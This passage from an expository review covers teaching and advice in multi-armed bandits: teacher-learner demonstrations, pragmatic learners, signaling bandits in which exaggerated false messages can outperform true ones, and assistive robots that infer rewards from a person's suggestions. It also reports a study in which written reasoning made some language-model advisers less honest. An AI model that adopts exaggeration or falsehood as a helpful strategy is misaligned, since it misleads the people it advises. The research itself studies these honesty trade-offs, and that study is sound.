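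These theorems don't include a teacher, but they help show where one would be useful. In a self-identifiable problem, the learner eventually corrects itself, so a demonstration can only save time. If the problem has a decoy, accepting a fixed loss to give one lesson may prevent a loss that would continue for the rest of the game.

### Learners that explore

In Stone and Kraus's first example of worthwhile teaching, µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 5, and a demonstration puts Arm1 in the lead with probability η. Teaching is still worthwhile there if the learner explores a little, which they checked with an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01.

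The exact totals are easy to work out. The learner now pulls the leading arm with probability 0.995 and the other with probability 0.005. Exploiting yields

10 + 0.995 × 5 + 0.005 × 9 = 15.02,

and teaching yields 14.02 + 3.96η, which is 16 when η is 1/2.

For any ε, the one-round test becomes

(1 − ε)q(µ1 − µ2) > µ∗ − µ1,

where q is again the probability that the demonstration changes which arm leads. Random pulls dilute the benefit because the learner ignores its averages on a share ε of its turns, while the teacher gives up the same amount for each demonstration. In this example, with q = 1/2, teaching is better as long as ε is below 1/2. Closer decisions are more sensitive. In the earlier binary example with p∗ lowered to 0.49, the demonstration gave up 0.09 and gained 0.096, so an ε of just over 0.06 would make exploiting better.

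When more rounds are left, exploration can also make a demonstration redundant. A stuck ε-greedy learner pulls Arm1 by chance with probability ε/2 per round, and that pull succeeds with probability 0.4. With ε = 0.01, it has only about a 6% chance of succeeding this way within 30 rounds, so it needs the teacher almost as much as a greedy learner does. With ε = 0.1, the chance rises to 45%.

A UCB1 learner recovers from an unlucky start on its own. Suppose Arm1 fails on its first pull and Arm2 succeeds, so the learner pulls Arm2 next. If Arm2 then fails twice in a row, Arm1's bonus is large enough to bring the learner back. Even if Arm2 keeps succeeding, the learner returns to Arm1 after four more pulls of Arm2. A demonstration could therefore save it at most a few bad pulls.

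For this learner, a demonstration can even delay the correction. Suppose that Arm1 has failed once and Arm2 has one success in two pulls. The UCB1 scores are 1.48 for Arm1 and 1.55 for Arm2, so the learner pulls Arm2 next. If that pull fails, it tries Arm1. But if the teacher first demonstrates Arm1 and fails, the second failure makes the learner less uncertain about Arm1, which shrinks Arm1's bonus. If Arm2 then fails, it still leads 1.37 to 1.27, so the learner pulls Arm2 again instead of trying Arm1.

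Limited exploration doesn't guarantee that a learner will recover. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) returns to the series of customers but gives each one several choices in a row. A customer may now test a doubtful product early to make better choices later, and others can use the resulting data. Even so, these small experiments may not add up to enough exploration.

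For any fixed number of choices per customer, there is a positive probability that customers try the better product only a few times and then abandon it, so their expected loss again grows in proportion to the number of customers. The main theorem covers two products with binary rewards, Beta prior beliefs, and a small cost for each choice. It holds whether customers care about their total reward, their best result or their worst. Learning fails because each customer stops experimenting once further tests are no longer worthwhile within their own short visit. The paper concludes that exploration from outside is still needed. A teacher could provide it if its own goal covers all the later rounds.

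### A learner that knows the teacher is informed

All these learners treat the teacher's payoffs as ordinary data and infer nothing from its choice of arm.

Suppose instead that both agents follow a convention that the teacher demonstrates only the better of the learner's arms. If the teacher pulls Arm1, the learner can infer that Arm1 is better, whether or not the pull succeeds. The result below follows from the model's payoffs and this convention, but Stone and Kraus did not test it.

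With one round left and p∗ = 0.5, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.16, suppose that the learner is about to pull Arm2. The expected totals are:

- Exploiting: 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66
- Teaching a greedy learner: at most 0.656
- Teaching a learner that knows the convention: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

A demonstration is now certain to change the learner's choice, so q is 1 in the one-round rule. Teaching is worthwhile whenever

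µ1 − µ2 > µ∗ − µ1.

The learner's past observations now matter only because they determine which arm it was about to pull. In this example, teaching would be worthwhile for any p∗ below 0.64, whereas with a greedy learner p∗ would have to be below 0.496.

The advice not to teach a learner with two untested arms also changes. With one round left, the team expects 0.8 if the teacher teaches, compared with 0.5 + (0.4 + 0.16)/2 = 0.78 if the teacher exploits and the learner guesses. In a longer game, the teacher can demonstrate Arm1 in the first round and pull Arm∗ after that. The team then expects 0.9r − 0.1 over r rounds, only 0.1 less than if the learner had known the ranking from the start. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it assumes that a payoff has the same effect on the learner whichever agent pulls the arm.

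This requires common knowledge of four facts, meaning that both agents know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. The facts are that the teacher is informed about the ranking, that it demonstrates only the better arm, that the learner will act on this, and that the learner can't pull Arm∗, so a pull of Arm∗ isn't a recommendation. Agents that have agreed nothing in advance can't assume any of this.

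The convention isn't arbitrary, though. Under the worst-arm rule, an optimal teacher never demonstrates Arm2 to a greedy learner with two arms. A learner that knew this could infer that any arm the teacher demonstrated was Arm1, even if the teacher still believed the learner was greedy. The two wouldn't have to agree on a convention, but the learner would have to know that the teacher was informed and planned well. The inference fails if the learner has three arms, because the best plan for a greedy learner then sometimes includes demonstrating the second-best arm.

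Teaching can be worthwhile even when the learner probably won't understand it. In the example where a successful demonstration would put Arm1 ahead, suppose the learner knows the convention with probability s and is otherwise greedy. Teaching then yields 0.656 + 0.144s, which exceeds the 0.66 from not teaching if s is above about 0.03. The threshold is this low because teaching a greedy learner yields almost as much as not teaching.

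The learner takes a larger risk, because it may follow a partner that knows no more than it does. Suppose the learner thinks the teacher follows the convention with probability a and otherwise picks one of the learner's arms at random. If the learner had no preference between the arms beforehand, one demonstration gives odds of (1 + a) to (1 − a) that the demonstrated arm is better, or 9 to 1 when a = 0.8. If a is 0, the learner can learn only from the payoff, not from the teacher's choice of arm.

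### Learners that model a planning teacher

Peltola and colleagues also built a learner that makes this kind of inference. Their teacher answers each of the learner's pulls with a 1 or a 0, which may be false.

The learner first works out how a planning teacher would answer in each possible world, assuming that the teacher usually gives the answer that leads to better future pulls but sometimes makes mistakes. It then uses Bayes' rule to favour the worlds in which the answer it received would have been sensible.

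Their two-arm example is close to the convention above. The teacher always answers 1 for the better arm and 0 for the worse one. A learner that treats the answers as ordinary rewards has to query both arms several times, but one that understands the plan and assumes the teacher makes no mistakes can identify the better arm from one answer about either arm. If the answer for one arm is 0, the learner can infer that the other is better, even though their payoffs are unrelated.

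The learner assumes the teacher believes it is teaching an ordinary learner. This avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The same assumption let the bandit learner draw a conclusion from the worst-arm rule.

For the main simulations, Peltola and colleagues drew 100 words from a set of 10,000 and chose one of them as the target. Each word was an arm, and words with meanings closer to the target's were more likely to pay 1. The learner chose words for 30 steps, and they repeated the experiment 100 times. They compared two kinds of teacher with three kinds of learner:

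| | Learner expects ordinary rewards | Learner expects a planning teacher | Learner allows for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher passes on ordinary rewards** | Baseline | Much worse | About the same as the baseline |
| **Teacher plans its answers** | Much better | Best | About as good as the best |

Planning helped even when the learner didn't know about it, and helped considerably more when the learner did. But a learner that wrongly expected a plan did much worse than the baseline, because it interpreted random payoffs as intentional. The learner that allowed for either possibility, and estimated how much weight to give each as it received more answers, largely avoided this problem.

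The benefit of teaching also depended on how much the learner could already learn from ordinary rewards. In a version of the task with more high-reward words, a planning teacher was less helpful to a learner that didn't model the teacher, but still considerably useful to one that did. Planning three or four steps ahead worked better than planning one step ahead, and learners did worse when their teachers often chose poor answers.

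Peltola and colleagues then tested ten students and researchers as teachers. Each participant had a target word and answered yes or no when the system asked whether other words were relevant to it. There were 20 targets, with 15 questions for each. One version of the system treated the answers as ordinary data, while the other allowed for the possibility that the teacher was planning. Participants didn't know which version they were using. The second version collected more reward on average, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

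The study suggests that people's answers contain some teaching intent that a learner can use. But the test was small, and participants lost nothing by answering as they did. It can't show whether people would give up reward to teach, or whether a learner could recognise a teacher that did.

### When the teacher misjudges the learner

A teacher also needs an accurate model of its learner. The teacher in the original bandit has one, because both agents see every payoff and the teacher knows the learner's rule. Recent work studies teachers that lack some of this knowledge.

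*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) considers two teachers who take turns with the same learner. Each teacher chooses lessons using its own model of what the learner believes, but doesn't see what the other has taught, so it may spend rounds on things the learner already knows. In the bandit, this would be like the new robot demonstrating a beach after somebody else had already shown the old robot how good it was. The learner keeps track of what each teacher probably thinks the learner knows, and can send a statement to correct the teacher's model.

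*A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) lets students respond when they can't use a lesson. The teacher suggests a feature that should help students identify a target, but some may be unable to observe it. A student that can't see the feature reports this, and the students can then ask a question before the teacher continues. The comparison includes teachers that continue without questions and have the same budget of 15 steps, so that any benefit from asking can be separated from the benefit of more lessons.

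The learner may also misinterpret the evidence. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) studies learners that sometimes misjudge whether a hypothesis fits an example. A naive learner acts as if it never made such errors, so one wrong judgement can make it reject the right hypothesis, much as one unlucky payoff can make a greedy learner abandon Arm1. A prudent learner chooses the hypothesis that appears to fit best overall. The teacher knows how often the learner makes errors and chooses examples that are likely to lead it close to the truth despite them.

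*Teaching the Harness* (2026) applies the question to language models. A stronger model writes instructions for a weaker one, which stays fixed along with its surrounding software, like the old robot's program. One version of the teacher can test the learner with diagnostic tasks and predict how it will fail before writing instructions. The other has no model of how the learner behaves. The experiment compares how well the learner performs with each teacher's instructions, using the same method to choose which instructions accompany each task. The teacher is absent when the learner attempts these tasks, so it has to write the instructions without seeing them.

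## Should an adviser say what to do or what things are worth?

A teacher that can use words can name the option to take or describe what the options are worth. The robots in Barrett and colleagues' model could suggest an arm or report the mean of an arm's past rewards. When every round offers the same two arms, a suggestion is enough, because a learner that follows the advice to pull Arm1 earns µ1 each time whatever it believes. The choice between the two kinds of advice matters more when the learner meets different options each time and the teacher can advise it only once.

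*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model of this problem called the signaling bandit. In it, an adviser knows what makes options valuable, and a listener has to choose among them.

### One message about nine mushrooms

In the version used with human participants, the adviser is a guide and the listener is a tourist picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of the two values:

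| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The tourist comes to a patch with three of the nine mushrooms and picks one. There are 84 possible patches. The guide knows all the values and the tourist knows none of them. The guide can send one message that assigns a value from −2 to +2 to one feature, such as "spots are +1". There are 30 possible messages, six of which are true.

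The listener takes the message literally. It considers every value from −2 to +2 equally likely for the other features, so it counts each of them as 0 on average. Its probability of choosing option a is then proportional to

exp(β × R(a)),

where R(a) is the reward it expects from a, and β measures how reliably it picks the option that looks best. A listener with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β is greedy. The simulations use β = 3, so an option that looks better by 1 is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be the listener's choice.

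The adviser picks a message by a rule of the same form, with the message's utility in place of the expected reward. Sumers and colleagues compare three definitions of utility:

- Belief: the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true values.
- Action: the logarithm of the probability that the listener takes the best option in the patch.
- Combined: the true reward that the listener's choice will bring on average.

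An adviser with the belief utility never sends a false message, but it has no preference among the six true ones, because each gives the value of exactly one feature. The other two utilities depend only on what the listener does next. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* makes a similar distinction, defining the epistemic utility of a response by the listener's beliefs before and after hearing it and treating practical relevance separately.

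The aims coincide when only one option gives a reward, as in the signaling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a simulation of that case, all three advisers sent only true messages and did equally well.

### When an exaggeration helps more than the truth

Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). If the guide says that spots are worth +1, the tourist picks the spotted mushroom with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.045, for an expected reward of 0.91 − 3 × 0.045 = 0.77. If the guide says that spots are worth +2, the tourist picks the spotted mushroom with probability 0.995, and the expected reward rises to 0.99.

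The same calculation gives the value of other messages, both here and averaged over all 84 patches:

| Message | True? | Reward in this patch | Average over all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots are +1 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Spots are +2 | No | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Red is +1 | No | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Blue is −2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Green is +2 | Yes | −0.67 | 1.28 |

The message about green is the most useful in general, but it doesn't help in a patch without green mushrooms, where the tourist still chooses at random.

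Exaggerating the value of spots compensates for the tourist's unreliability. A perfectly greedy tourist would take the spotted mushroom whether or not the guide exaggerated. In other patches, a false message is better even for a greedy tourist. Suppose the options are spotted blue (−1), solid red (0) and striped red (−1). The true message that spots are +1 leads the tourist to take the blue mushroom. A true message about blue or stripes rules out one bad option, but the tourist must then guess between the other two and gets −0.5 on average. If the guide says that solid mushrooms are +2, the tourist takes the best one and gets 0. But this false belief may later lead the tourist to choose a solid blue mushroom over a better spotted red one.

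Sumers and colleagues ran their simulations with coloured shapes that had the same values. The belief adviser earned the listener an average of 0.54 per choice. Advisers that considered only the current three options earned it much more, 1.18 with the action utility and 1.28 with the combined one, but only about a third of their messages were true. When the listener used the same messages to choose from other sets of three, its average reward fell to 0.49 and 0.52, slightly below the belief adviser's 0.54.

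When the combined adviser had to consider all nine options at once, its share of true messages rose from 36% to 53%, and the listener's average reward over all sets of three rose to 0.95. A version that always picked the best message chose "green is +2", which is true and yields 1.28. An adviser that considered only the single best option, the green circle, still rated that message and the false message "circles are +2" equally.

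Whether an adviser with a broad enough view has a reason to lie depends partly on where the scale ends. Green is worth +2, the highest value a message can state. If the guide could say that green is worth +3, and the tourist believed it, the tourist would pick green mushrooms more reliably and earn slightly more. The table shows the same effect for spots, where exaggeration works better than the truth both in the first patch and across all patches.

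### How much people care about the truth

Human advisers don't behave like any of these three. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with a signaling game and found that people make a graded trade-off between telling the truth and improving the listener's choice. Their model gives a message the utility

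λ × (listener's expected reward) + (1 − λ) × T,

where T is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. An adviser with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's reward.

Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal version of the model on Hawkins's website, lists the values of λ that best fitted the participants' choices:

| Task | Encouraged to favour truth | No encouragement | Encouraged to favour usefulness |
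|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any of the 30 messages | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Decide whether to endorse a given message | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Under this formula, switching from a true message to a false one lowers T by 2, so the false message has the higher utility only if it raises the listener's expected reward by more than 2(1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is about 1.6 when λ = 0.55 and about 0.67 when λ = 0.75. In the first patch above, saying that spots are +2 instead of +1 raises the expected reward by only 0.21, so a guide with either weight would usually tell the truth there. The exaggeration has the higher utility only if λ is above about 0.90.

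The full formula can also subtract a penalty for the message. Linglib sets this penalty to zero by default but includes an optional one for negative statements, based on what the main model failed to explain in the first experiment. A teacher that has to demonstrate loses a turn, but the adviser in this model gives up only the other messages it could have sent.

### Instructions and descriptions

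The messages so far describe values and leave the choice to the listener. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) adds instructions, each naming one of the nine mushrooms. A literal listener takes the named mushroom if the patch contains it and otherwise picks at random.

They also added a horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit. The guide sees the first patch but not the later ones, which are random, and it speaks only once. The utility of a message is its average reward per patch:

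(1/H) × (reward in the first patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average over all patches).

In the first example, "take the spotted red one" is certain to earn 1 in the first patch. But a random patch contains that mushroom only a third of the time, and the tourist averages −0.125 when it doesn't. The instruction is therefore worth 1/3 − (2/3) × 0.125 = 0.25 in later patches. Its utility and that of three true descriptions change with the horizon as follows:

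| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Spots are +1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Blue is −2 | 0.50 | **0.73** | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| Green is +2 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

The guide should give the instruction if the tourist visits only this patch, warn against blue if they visit two to four patches, and recommend green if they visit five or more. Sumers and colleagues' simulated guide went through similar stages. Its messages first favoured the spotted red mushroom, then described blue, and finally described green, although the first patch had no green mushrooms.

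The variety of future choices matters as much as their number. If every patch contained all nine mushrooms, the guide could say "take the spotted green one" and the tourist would earn 3 every time. If the guide said "green is +2" instead, the tourist would earn only about 2, because they wouldn't know which of the three green mushrooms was best. The instruction would be better at any horizon. Larger patches are closer to this case. With five mushrooms per patch instead of three, the named mushroom is available 5/9 of the time, and a single description is less likely to identify the best option. Sumers and colleagues found that their guide used more instructions as the patches grew.

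A longer horizon has a simpler effect on advice than on demonstrations. In the earlier binary bandit, the best action switched between exploiting and teaching several times as rounds were added, because the learner also learned from its own pulls and a failed demonstration could delay its recovery. The tourist in this formula learns nothing from the mushrooms it picks, so a longer horizon only shifts weight from the first patch to the later ones, and the ranking of any two messages can reverse at most once.

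### What human guides said

Sumers and colleagues tested these predictions online. They recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each participant sent one message to each of 28 tourists, for 2,772 messages in total. The tourists were visiting one, two or four patches. Participants saw the first patch and chose from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They received no feedback on what the tourists did.

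They mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit, and descriptions to the others. The shift was large between one patch and two, and much smaller between two and four (p = 0.04). Most people used both kinds of message. According to the appendix, three used only instructions and three only descriptions, which leaves 93 who used both (the main text has 96).

Unlike the model, the participants almost always chose true descriptions, even when an exaggeration would have helped the tourist more. This fits the 2023 results.

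### When the listener misjudges the adviser's horizon

A listener can learn more from a message by asking why the adviser chose it. If the guide says "take the spotted red one" when there is also a solid red mushroom in the patch, a tourist who assumes the guide wanted to help can infer that spots are worth more than a solid cap, and use this later when choosing between two green mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues call such a listener pragmatic. It favours the feature values that would have made the message a sensible choice, as did Peltola and colleagues' learner that expected a planning teacher.

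The listener's inference depends on how far ahead the guide was thinking, or its horizon. If the guide had only the first patch in mind, spotted red may just have been the best of the three options there. If it had four patches in mind, the same instruction suggests that spotted red is good in general, which is an overestimate here. Instead of assuming one horizon in advance, a listener can consider several and use the message to help choose between them, since an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a longer one.

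Sumers and colleagues gave the participants' 2,772 messages to artificial listeners of each kind. They measured the reward each message would bring across all 84 patches, where perfect choices would average 1.75. They also measured each listener's regret as it continued learning from its own rewards for 25 choices. The listener made these choices by Thompson sampling, which means it drew one set of feature values at random from its current beliefs and acted as if that set were true.

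| Listener | Average reward after the message | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no message | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Misjudging the horizon therefore did less harm than taking every message literally. Assuming a horizon of 1 lost more than assuming a horizon of 4, although three patches out of four are also more than many of these guides had in mind.

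The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.01 more than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to participants not following the theory exactly. I would not read much into such a small difference, because they tuned a setting of both listeners on the same messages, and the listener that knew the horizon did better when they measured regret.

 Each fixed assumption was wrong for about two-thirds of the messages, since the three horizons were about equally common.

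Pragmatic reading helped only with instructions. Compared with a literal reading, inferring the guide's reasons raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The pragmatic listener modeled the guide as caring only about the tourist's reward and possibly exaggerating, so it discounted statements such as "spots are +1", even though participants nearly always told the truth. Based on these figures, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

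Literal obedience also did lasting harm in the test where listeners kept learning. Of the participants' instructions, 57% named a mushroom other than the best of the nine. A literal listener had to keep taking the named mushroom whenever it was available, even after learning from its own rewards that another was better. The pragmatic listeners treated the instruction as evidence, so they could eventually overrule it.

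### Language models as advisers

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the guide's role to seven language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and versions of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Newer models have since replaced all seven. They showed each model the feature values, asked it to choose among the 30 descriptions, and collected 30 responses for each patch.

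Fitting the same λ as in the human experiments gave 0.35 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for GPT-4 Turbo, close to the value for people encouraged to favour truth. Both models always told the truth and were generally helpful, so truthfulness and helpfulness rarely have to conflict when the adviser can choose its message freely.

Asking a model to reason in writing before answering often made it more helpful and less honest. It raised λ from 0.50 to 0.85 in the instruction-trained version of Mixtral and from 0.15 to 0.30 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but barely changed it in the two GPT-4 models. Training on human preferences improved both honesty and helpfulness in the two models that Liu and colleagues could test before and after that training.

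In a second experiment, the models had to either endorse a given message or stay silent. With a neutral prompt and written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo refused to endorse false messages, no matter how helpful they were. It endorsed some of them when the prompt encouraged helpfulness, though fewer than people did. The results were similar when the options were houses or restaurant meals.

These experiments measure what advice the models give, not how much it helps a weaker model. The tourist is fictional, a formula predicts its choices, and sending messages carries no penalty. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models make the choices themselves, but their teacher is the UCB algorithm and the help comes during training. Models trained on the teacher's signals consistently had lower regret than models trained only on the task's rewards. Some that imitated the teacher's choices matched or beat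 it. UCB recommends a choice in every situation, so imitating it avoids the main weakness of an instruction that names one mushroom. UCB also has no rewards of its own to give up when it teaches.

*AdviSD* (2026) trains an adviser for the most capable language models available. Its theoretical analysis separates situations where advice can change the outcome from those where it can't. The adviser learns from corrections after failures. As its advice improves, it prevents more of the failures that advice can prevent, so a growing share of the remaining corrections comes from cases where the advice made no difference. Those corrections give weaker support to the better advice and can pull the adviser back towards having no preference. A bandit teacher would make a similar mistake if it judged its demonstrations by rounds where no payoff could have changed the learner's choice.

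An adviser may also pass on its own biases. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studies how language models choose between two arms and proposes a further experiment that would compare biased advisers with randomised ones, to measure how much of a model's bias reaches a person through the wording of its advice.

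## What if the less capable agent is the one who sees the rewards?

In the earlier models, the agent we design knows at least as much about the rewards as its teammates. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person without seeing any rewards. In their example, a person organising her desk doesn't yet know which arrangement suits her, so she tries several. She can tell how much she likes each one, but the robot only sees what she asks for.

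Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and what they paid.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

| | Stone and Kraus | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent we design | Teacher | Robot |
| Who knows the arms' expected payoffs at the start | The teacher | Nobody |
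| Who sees each payoff | Both agents | Only the person |
| Who controls the pulls | Each agent on its own turn, though the learner can't pull Arm∗ | The robot, in every round |
| What the other agent contributes | Its own pulls | Suggestions |
| What the designed agent wants | The largest total payoff | The largest total payoff for the person |

The robot can still teach by pulling an arm so that the person sees another payoff from it. But unlike a teacher who already knows which arm to show, the robot has to infer this from her suggestions.

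### What a suggestion reveals

Suppose two arms, A and B, each give a reward of 1 or 0. The robot pulls A and then B, and the person suggests an arm after each pull. Under the win-stay-lose-shift rule, she suggests the same arm again if the reward was 1 and the other arm if it was 0. The table compares this with the greedy rule, which tries untested arms first.

| A pays | B pays | Win-stay-lose-shift suggests | Greedy rule suggests |
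|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A, then B | B, then either |
| 1 | 0 | A, then A | B, then A |
| 0 | 1 | B, then B | B, then B |
| 0 | 0 | B, then A | B, then either |

Under win-stay-lose-shift, each combination of rewards leads to a different pair of suggestions, so the robot can work out both rewards. A greedy person's first suggestion reveals nothing, because she suggests the untested B whether A gave 0 or 1. If she then suggests A, the robot can rule out only the case where A gave 0 and B gave 1. If every reward was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and she breaks ties at random, the probability that A gave 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

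Later greedy suggestions can reveal even less. If A has three successes in four pulls and B has one in three, another pull of A brings its average to either 4/5 or 3/5, and she suggests A in both cases.

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor way to play alone. With success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.16, the person leaves the better arm after 60% of its pulls and the worse arm after 84%. In the long run she pulls the better arm only 58% of the time and earns 0.1 less per round than she would by always pulling it.

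A robot that knows she follows this rule can recover every reward and use any bandit algorithm. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that the team can match the lowest regret possible for a single player who sees the rewards. This works for any number of arms, because a switch always means that the last pull gave a reward of 0. The result requires rewards of 1 or 0 and a person who follows the rule without mistakes.

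### When the robot can find the best arm

The robot's task is easy if the person already knows her preferences and only makes occasional random errors. Suppose she suggests each arm with a fixed probability, and the best arm most often. The robot can then pull whichever arm she has suggested most so far. Let f∗ be the probability that she suggests the best arm and fi the probability that she suggests another arm, Armi. After t rounds, the probability that Armi has at least as many suggestions as the best arm is at most

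e^(−t(√f∗ − √fi)²).

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the robot's total expected loss from pulling arm i is at most (µ∗ − µi)/(√f∗ − √fi)², where µ∗ is now the expected payoff of the person's best arm. With suggestion probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and expected payoffs of 0.4 and 0.16, this bound is 0.43, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, regret has to grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

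If the person is still learning, the problem is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit, because the robot can't learn more about the arms from her suggestions than it would from the rewards themselves. But Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can still help if she suggests the arm with the highest average reward strictly more often than any other, as greedy and ε-greedy people do. The team can then be consistent, meaning that its average regret per round approaches zero.

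The robot sets aside some rounds for exploration, such as rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and uses them to pull each arm in turn. In all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The proof has four steps:

1. The exploration rounds never stop, so the person sees more and more payoffs from every arm, and her averages approach the true expected payoffs.
2. From some point on, the best arm has the highest average, so she suggests it more often than any other.
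3. These suggestions eventually outnumber her earlier mistaken ones, and the robot then pulls the best arm in every round that it hasn't set aside.
4. The exploration rounds make up 10% of the first 100 rounds but only 1% of the first 10,000, so their effect on average regret disappears.

The robot therefore retests arms that a greedy person would have abandoned after a bad start. Since it doesn't know which arm she has underrated, it has to keep testing all of them.

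No robot can succeed if the suggestions contain too little information. Chan and colleagues show that if N arms are equally likely to be the best and the robot may pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions so far must contain at least (1 − f)log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and f = 0.1, that is 0.8 bits. With two arms the bound is never positive, so it sets no requirement. The robot's choice of arms also affects how much information the suggestions can contain, because the person can't convey anything about arms she hasn't seen.

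### The cost of assuming that she knows what she wants

Pulling the most suggested arm works well for a person who knows her preferences, but it can make a learner's mistake permanent. Suppose a learner knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.3 but has never tried the other, which gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. She suggests the unknown arm, the robot pulls it, and with probability 0.6 it gives 0. If it does, she then suggests the safe arm.

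Each arm now has one suggestion. If the robot breaks the tie by following her latest one, it pulls the safe arm. She learns nothing new, so she suggests the safe arm again, and the team loses 0.1 per round forever. After 1,000 rounds the robot has 999 suggestions for the safe arm, but they all result from a single failed pull. Chan and colleagues use a bandit of this kind to prove that the most-suggested-arm rule can be inconsistent when the learner is greedy.

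They also measured how well a robot can estimate the arms' success probabilities from five choices by a simulated learner. When the robot wrongly assumed that the learner already knew her preferences, its estimate was worse than its initial uniform guess for three of five learning rules. When it knew her learning rule, its estimate was better than the initial guess for all five.

### Helping simulated people

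The main experiments used four arms that paid 1 or 0, with success probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and games of 50 rounds. The simulated person followed one of five learning rules:

- ε-greedy, with ε = 0.1
- win-stay-lose-shift
- Thompson sampling
- upper credible limit, which adds random noise to a UCB-like rule and serves as a model of human behaviour
- the Gittins index, the best possible rule for an endless game with discounted rewards

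A sixth simulated person knew the success probabilities and picked the best arm except for occasional random choices.

For each rule, Chan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent neural network to act as the robot. In each round, the network received the last arm pulled and the person's new suggestion, and returned a probability for each arm. The training program played 100 batches of 5,000 simulated games each, adjusting the network after each batch to increase the total reward. The program used the rewards to make these adjustments, but the network never received them as input.

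They tested the networks over 100,000 games. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help, including when a network trained for one kind of person helped a different kind.

| Person's actual rule | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes she knows her preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
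| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, the robot helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, which already played almost perfectly. A robot that copied all of that learner's suggestions would have lost nothing, so the loss of 0.71 comes from imperfect training.

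Learners that do better alone don't necessarily do better with help. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from help. Its regret fell from a little over 7 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index without help. Across 12 rules, including more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, the more information a rule's suggestions contained about the best arm, the lower its regret tended to be with help (correlation −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help. Many of the 12 rules are variants of the same two, so I would treat the correlation more as an illustration of the theory than as independent evidence for it.

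When the robot assumed that the person already knew her preferences, its help harmed four of the five learners. Assuming the wrong learning rule gave a better result than this in 16 of the 20 possible mismatches. It was still risky, because the ε-greedy learner benefited only from a robot that expected an ε-greedy learner.

Chan and colleagues also tried two other ways to share control. In one, the robot and the person take turns pulling arms, much like Stone and Kraus's agents. In the other, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. In this second setup, the robot developed a three-stage strategy. It first pulled the arms evenly so that the person could learn about them, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm it inferred was best. When Chan and colleagues trained the robot to help someone who already knew her preferences, it skipped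 the first stage.

Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful with shared control, because the team had to accept the payoff from every arm the person chose. When she only suggested an arm, the robot could learn from her suggestion and then pull a different one.

Pulling the arms evenly may not be the best way to help a real person find out what she likes. The economics paper *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who discover their tastes by experience, and concludes that more experience doesn't always improve learning. In its model, people learn most accurately when they try one good at a time, because they can then tell which good caused which experience.

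### Tests with real people

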